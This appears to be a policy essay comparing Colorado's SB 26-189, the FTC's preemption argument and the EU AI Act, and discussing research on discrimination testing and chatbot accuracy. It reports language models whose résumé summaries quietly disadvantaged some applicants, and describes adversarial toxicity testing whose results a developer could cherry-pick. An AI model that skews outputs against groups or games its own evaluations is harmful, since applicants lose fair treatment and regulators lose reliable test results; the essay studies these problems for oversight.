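The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* sets rules for systems used in consequential decisions, which are those about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits. A developer must tell deployers what its system is for, what kinds of data it learned from and where it is known to fail. A deployer must warn people that it uses the system and, if a decision goes against someone, explain the system's part in it within 30 days.

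The person can then correct false personal data and ask for a human review, which the deployer must offer where "commercially reasonable". The act's accuracy rule covers the facts used in a decision but excludes opinions, predictions and scores. For example, a rejected job applicant could correct the dates of her last job, but could not demand a correction of the score the system gave her.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. An applicant can still sue for discrimination under existing state law, and the court will divide fault between the system's developer and the employer that used it. If the court awarded her $100,000 and found the developer 30% at fault, the developer's share would be $30,000. The developer is liable only if the employer used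 the system as the developer intended, and neither company can use a contract to pass its share to the other.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) predicts that these liability rules may lead companies to keep the safeguards that the new law no longer requires. A developer that might have to pay damages over a biased hiring tool has a reason to test it, even if no one requires an annual report.

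### Whether federal law overrides Colorado's

The FTC accepts that reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency cites the new act's liability section in its proposed policy statement and finds no real improvement on the 2024 law, since developers could still be liable for discriminatory results when customers use their products. The FTC thinks this risk of liability will make companies distort their systems' outputs. It considers undisclosed distortion deceptive under Section 5 and concludes that Section 5 overrides the state law by implication.

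A federal law can override a state law if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. The FTC would have trouble showing that companies cannot obey both, because SB 26-189 does not require a developer to alter any output, let alone secretly. The FTC allows steering that a company discloses prominently, so a developer could correct its hiring tool, tell its customers and comply with both laws. Colorado's documentation rules make such disclosure more likely.

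The obstruction argument is somewhat better, because the threat of damages can change a product as effectively as a direct order. But a developer can often reduce bias without making the product's output less true, for instance by using better data. Congress itself restricts disparate impact in hiring under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, so it would be strange if a federal ban on deceptive trade prevented a state from applying the same principle. The administration rejects disparate-impact liability in lending, but an executive order cannot repeal a statute.

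A real conflict would arise if a state required a lender's model to overstate one group's repayment record and hide this from the lender. Colorado's act has no such requirement. Spencer Fane expects courts to settle the question, and warns that a later administration could use the FTC's theory against state laws that the current administration favors.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block Colorado's original act on other grounds. According to CFO Dive, the company objected that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague. The Justice Department moved to join the case, arguing that the act denied people equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact while exempting some discrimination meant to advance "diversity".

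SB 26-189 has neither that duty nor that exemption, and it does not mention algorithmic discrimination, so most of what xAI and the government challenged is gone. But *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a court order of 27 April allowed xAI to file new claims after the legislature replaced the law. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that the case could delay the January start.

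### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU has kept the kind of duty that Colorado abandoned, but postponed it. Its AI Act sets the strictest rules for high-risk systems, including those used in hiring and education. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to examine training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to take steps against them. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", which developers must state in the instructions for use.

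These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and toys. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 set these dates, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind most chatbots, are already in force but require less. Developers must document how they built their models, including any methods they used to detect bias in the data, but they do not have to reach any set level of accuracy. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and its developers must also test it and reduce any risks they find. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models and fine their developers up to 3% of global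 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

Li, Yi and Chen (2026), in *Accuracy paradox*, criticise this arrangement because hallucination does not depend on a model's size, so small models can mislead people too. They add that the code of practice for the largest models lists risks such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks but not hallucination. They also include CV evaluation among the uses that the accuracy rule does not cover, but this is wrong at least for hiring, since employment is one of the act's high-risk areas.

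### Rules for answers and rules for decisions

SB 26-189 exempts a chatbot that answers questions or generates content if it is not marketed, configured or intended for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids that use. The act therefore does not cover such a chatbot when it gives a Nigerian woman American advice about marriage or invents a court case.

If an employer sets up the same chatbot to rank applicants, the exemption probably doesn't apply, because the employer intends it for a consequential decision. The employer would then have to give applicants notice and an explanation. The chatbot's developer would not be liable for discrimination under the act if it had never offered the product for hiring.

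| Law | An ordinary chatbot answer | A decision about a person |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Exempt on the two conditions above | Notice, explanation, correction of personal data, human review |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Not covered | Bias checks on data and an appropriate level of accuracy |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose rules | Covered only through duties on the model's developer | The same |
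| EU AI Act, transparency rules | The user must know that it is an AI system | The same, if the person deals with the system directly |
| GDPR accuracy principle | Covers personal data | Covers personal data |
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Covers deceptive claims about the chatbot | Covers deceptive claims about the system |

None of these laws directly requires ordinary answers to be culturally fair. The closest thing to a general accuracy rule for such answers is the GDPR's accuracy principle, which covers only personal data. A user who asks about tax law or the history of Kenya gets a notice that she is talking to a machine, but she can't tell from it whether the answer is right.

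### A hiring tool that passes a fairness test

Even where the law covers a decision, a company can run a standard test and miss discrimination. In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) built an example around a language model that summarises résumés for a hiring manager. They had GPT-4o write 250 résumés without names for a social worker's job. They then made four copies of each, identical except for a name and email address typical of white, Black, Asian or Hispanic Americans.

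Five small models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, summarised the résumés. The researchers scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears in the model's version. A much larger model wrote the references. If a reference has 100 words and the model's summary includes 40 of them, the score is about 0.40. A common fairness test checks that every group gets equally good output, and all five models passed, with scores differing between groups by no more than 0.02. Llama-2-7B had the highest average score, so a company would probably have chosen it.

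The researchers then had another language model decide whom to interview based on the summaries. With Llama-2-7B's summaries, it chose white candidates at a rate about 5% higher than Black or Hispanic candidates, although the résumés were the same. With summaries from Gemma-2-2B, which had a slightly lower ROUGE score, the largest gap was under 2%.

To check whether the bias came from the simulated manager's response to the names, the researchers had Llama-2-7B summarise résumés without names, then added the names before the manager read the summaries. The bias fell sharply, so most of it had come from the summaries.

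One pair, written by the least fair of the five models, Qwen-2, shows how a summary can disadvantage someone without a false statement:

| | "John Harris" | "Diego Hernandez" |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE score | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Positive tone | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Length in characters | 1,009 | 733 |
| Mentions of emotional intelligence | 1 | 0 |
| Result | Interview | No interview |

Hernandez's summary had a better ROUGE score than Harris's. It does not contradict Harris's summary, but it reduces Hernandez's work with homeless people to "support for underserved populations" and leaves out his photography. A fact-checker would have found no errors in it. The summary was both inaccurate and unfair only in the sense that it left out true information, and neither the usual accuracy tests nor equal ROUGE scores would reveal those omissions.

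Zollo and colleagues do not present this as a realistic picture of hiring. The résumés and the manager were artificial, and companies have long since replaced the models. The gap also might not break the law. As a rule of thumb, US agencies treat a group's selection rate as suspicious if it is below four-fifths of the highest rate for any group. If a company interviewed 50% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the ratio would be nine-tenths, which is above that threshold. But among 10,000 Black applicants, the difference would mean 500 fewer interviews.

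The example shows a weakness in Colorado's new law, SB 26-189. The law excludes systems that only summarise information for a human reviewer, unless they produce a score, recommendation "or other inference" that materially influences the outcome. An employer could argue that the exclusion covers résumé summaries. A rejected applicant could reply that deciding what to leave out is an inference. The attorney general's rules could settle this, and if they exclude such summaries, applicants would lose the notice and explanation that might have alerted them to the problem. Existing discrimination law would still apply to the hiring decision.

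### Tests that let the developer choose the result

The EU's AI Act may face a similar problem. It requires developers of the largest models to carry out adversarial testing with "standardised protocols", but Zollo and colleagues argue that the methods for finding discrimination are not yet standard enough for this.

The second experiment used seven models to write 1,000 hostile question templates each. The questions, aimed at women, were put to four chatbots to measure how often each gave a toxic reply. Across the questions from all seven models, Llama3-8B was clearly the worst chatbot. If only Mistral-7B had written the questions, Llama3-8B would have looked like the best. A developer could choose Mistral-7B in good faith, or try all seven and report the result it liked.

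The length of the conversation also affects how discriminatory a model appears. Gemma-2-9B seemed less discriminatory than the smaller Gemma-2-2B when each test was a single question, but more discriminatory when the question came mid-conversation. People mostly use chatbots in conversation, so the single-question test would have favoured the wrong model.

Zollo and colleagues suggest testing with several attackers and publishing the prompts and code. For hiring tools, a regulator could go further and require developers to report what happens to applicants as well as the quality of the text. That would have exposed the problem with Llama-2-7B. Such reporting is much harder for a general chatbot, because its answers don't lead to a single decision that anyone can count.

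### When correcting bias makes answers less accurate

Whether fairness reduces accuracy depends on what the developer corrects. Hiding candidates' names from Llama-2-7B removed most of the bias without withholding any information about their ability to do the job. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiment, better data also reduced bias by bringing predictions closer to people's true scores.

Other corrections have done damage. Varying people's race and sex made Gemini's historical pictures false, though it would have been harmless in a picture of "a doctor", where there are no historical facts to get wrong. Czolgowski and Iyasele retrained a model, which made its answers match those of Americans more closely but those of Chinese respondents less closely.

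These cases do not measure how often a fairness correction makes a chatbot state falsehoods, which is what the FTC most needs to know. A direct test would ask a model the same factual questions before and after the correction, including questions about real differences between groups. The tester would have to report errors based on stereotypes separately from false claims that two groups are the same, because the total score might not change. A model might answer 90 of 100 questions correctly both times if the correction removed five errors of the first kind and added five of the second.

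Li and colleagues cite Chen's earlier argument that equality sometimes requires people to ignore accurate facts. Under anti-discrimination law, for example, an insurer may have to charge men and women the same price even if one sex has more accidents. This is easy to confuse with requiring falsehood, but the insurer does not have to deny the difference, and a chatbot can give the true figures to a customer who asks about accident rates. Most of the conflict between fairness and accuracy disappears if the law limits what a company may use in a decision but does not restrict factual answers.

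### Political slant and factual error

Political slant causes similar confusion, because people often call an answer inaccurate when they disagree with its politics. To measure slant, testers typically give a model political statements, such as "the government should control rents", and record how far it agrees. They add up the answers to place the model on two scales, one from left to right on economics and the other from authoritarian to libertarian. Li and colleagues cite a study by Azzopardi and Moshfeghi that found measurable leanings in 21 models from seven companies.

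These tests have the same weaknesses as value surveys, and their results also depend on where the questionnaire's writer puts the centre. If Rozado and Tetlock are right about raters, even a broad cross-section of the public could not supply a neutral centre. Slant can also vary with language. Li and colleagues describe research in which the same GPT model gave more interdependent, holistic answers in Chinese and more individualist, analytical ones in English.

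None of this measures whether the model gets facts right. For that, a tester needs questions with established answers, some of them awkward for the left and some for the right. In an invented example, two models might score as follows:

| | Right answers on facts awkward for the right | Right answers on facts awkward for the left | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Model B | 98% | 86% | 92% |

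Model B is more accurate overall, but its mistakes favour one side, which would give a regulator reason to ask why. Model A's mistakes favour neither side, but its answers might still favour rent control whenever a user asks for an opinion. That would be a political slant without any factual error. A regulator using a single official measure of "accuracy" could penalise Model A for that slant and pass Model B because it scored better.

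The distinction is not always clear. Whether rent control reduces the housing supply is partly a factual question, and economists have better evidence on that than on whether rent control is fair. A model's output can also mislead by including some true facts and omitting others, as the résumé summaries did. But a law that punishes only checkable falsehoods gives officials much less power over opinion than one that punishes slant, and a company can still publish the results of slant tests for users who care about them.

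### The accuracy paradox

Even if a law made chatbots more accurate, Li and colleagues argue, the remaining mistakes could become more dangerous. They call this the accuracy paradox. As a system improves, people trust it more and check it less, so they are more likely to act on any error it makes. Li and colleagues say that in medicine or law, even one or two wrong answers in a thousand could cause serious trouble.

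A simple calculation shows when this would outweigh the benefit. If checking always catches an error, the share of answers that mislead someone is the error rate times the share of answers that users don't check.

| | Less accurate chatbot | More accurate chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 10% | 2% |
| Answers that users do not check | 50% | 95% |
| Wrong answers that users accept | 5% | 1.9% |

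In this invented case, each remaining error is nearly twice as likely to get through, as Li and colleagues fear, but the total number that get through still falls by more than half. If users start by checking half the answers, the unchecked share can at most double, so any improvement that more than halves the error rate will reduce the total. The paradox is weaker still if users already leave more than 90% of answers unchecked, the figure the FTC cites. Even if they then stopped checking altogether, cutting errors by a tenth would be enough to make up for it.

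The argument is stronger if trust also changes what people ask. After a year of good answers about recipes and train times, someone may start asking about drug doses. If the average accepted error then did three times as much harm, the more accurate chatbot in the table would do more harm overall than the less accurate one (1.9 × 3 = 5.7, against 5).

The evidence that accuracy leads to trust is mixed. Li and colleagues cite a survey in which office workers who had more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically when they used it, though people are not always good judges of their own thinking. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiment favoured the reliable assistant only when told the correct answers. So a chatbot could become more accurate without its users noticing, and they could trust an inaccurate one just as much.

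Li and colleagues also use "hallucination" more broadly than most researchers do, to include flattery, oversimplification and giving a false impression of consensus. Some answers with these faults contain no false statement, so almost by definition, greater factual accuracy will not fix them. Li and colleagues still want developers to improve accuracy, and part of their complaint about the AI Act is that it requires too little of it from ordinary chatbots.

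### Whether regulators could enforce the alternative

Li and colleagues want an "epistemic impact assessment" that goes beyond accuracy to examine whether people can tell how far to trust a system's answers. Auditors would look at the company's safeguards, then the model, then the product in use. They would also check that a chatbot shows more than one perspective on disputed subjects and draws on varied sources. Li and colleagues say they have not tried to design the institutions for this.

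Parts of such a law would be easy to enforce. An auditor can measure calibration by comparing a model's stated confidence with its results. If the model claims to be 90% sure of 200 answers and gets 150 right, its accuracy is 75% and it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. The auditor can also count how often the model declines to answer. Li and colleagues would have AI search tools disclose the languages and countries of their sources, which an auditor could count as easily. Such a rule would have exposed the chatbots that answered Hindi questions from English Wikipedia.

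Other parts would need experiments on users. A regulator could test whether a chatbot causes misplaced trust by planting errors in its answers and counting how many people act on them, with and without a warning about uncertainty. That is practical for a few products in medicine or law but would be expensive for every chatbot. Someone would also have to decide how much misplaced trust is too much. It would be very hard to show which company's chatbot was responsible for broader harms, such as a gradual narrowing of public opinion.

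The duty to present several perspectives is the hardest to enforce fairly, because an official would have to decide which subjects are disputed and which views should be included. An answer about abortion should probably describe more than one moral position, but an answer about whether vaccines cause autism should not treat the two sides as equal, and governments disagree even about that. Li and colleagues recognise that too much state interference could amount to censorship. In the United States, such a rule would also face the free-speech objections raised against the FTC's plan.

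Li and colleagues' plan also has a legal gap. They would attach the new assessment to two existing duties in the AI Act, which are to assess effects on fundamental rights and to manage systemic risk. The first applies only to some users of high-risk systems, and the second only to the largest models. Neither would cover a small company's chatbot that answers questions about tax or health, although Li and colleagues criticise the act for leaving out that kind of product. The EU would have to write a new duty for it. The measurable parts of their proposal, calibration and sources, would be the easiest to put into law.
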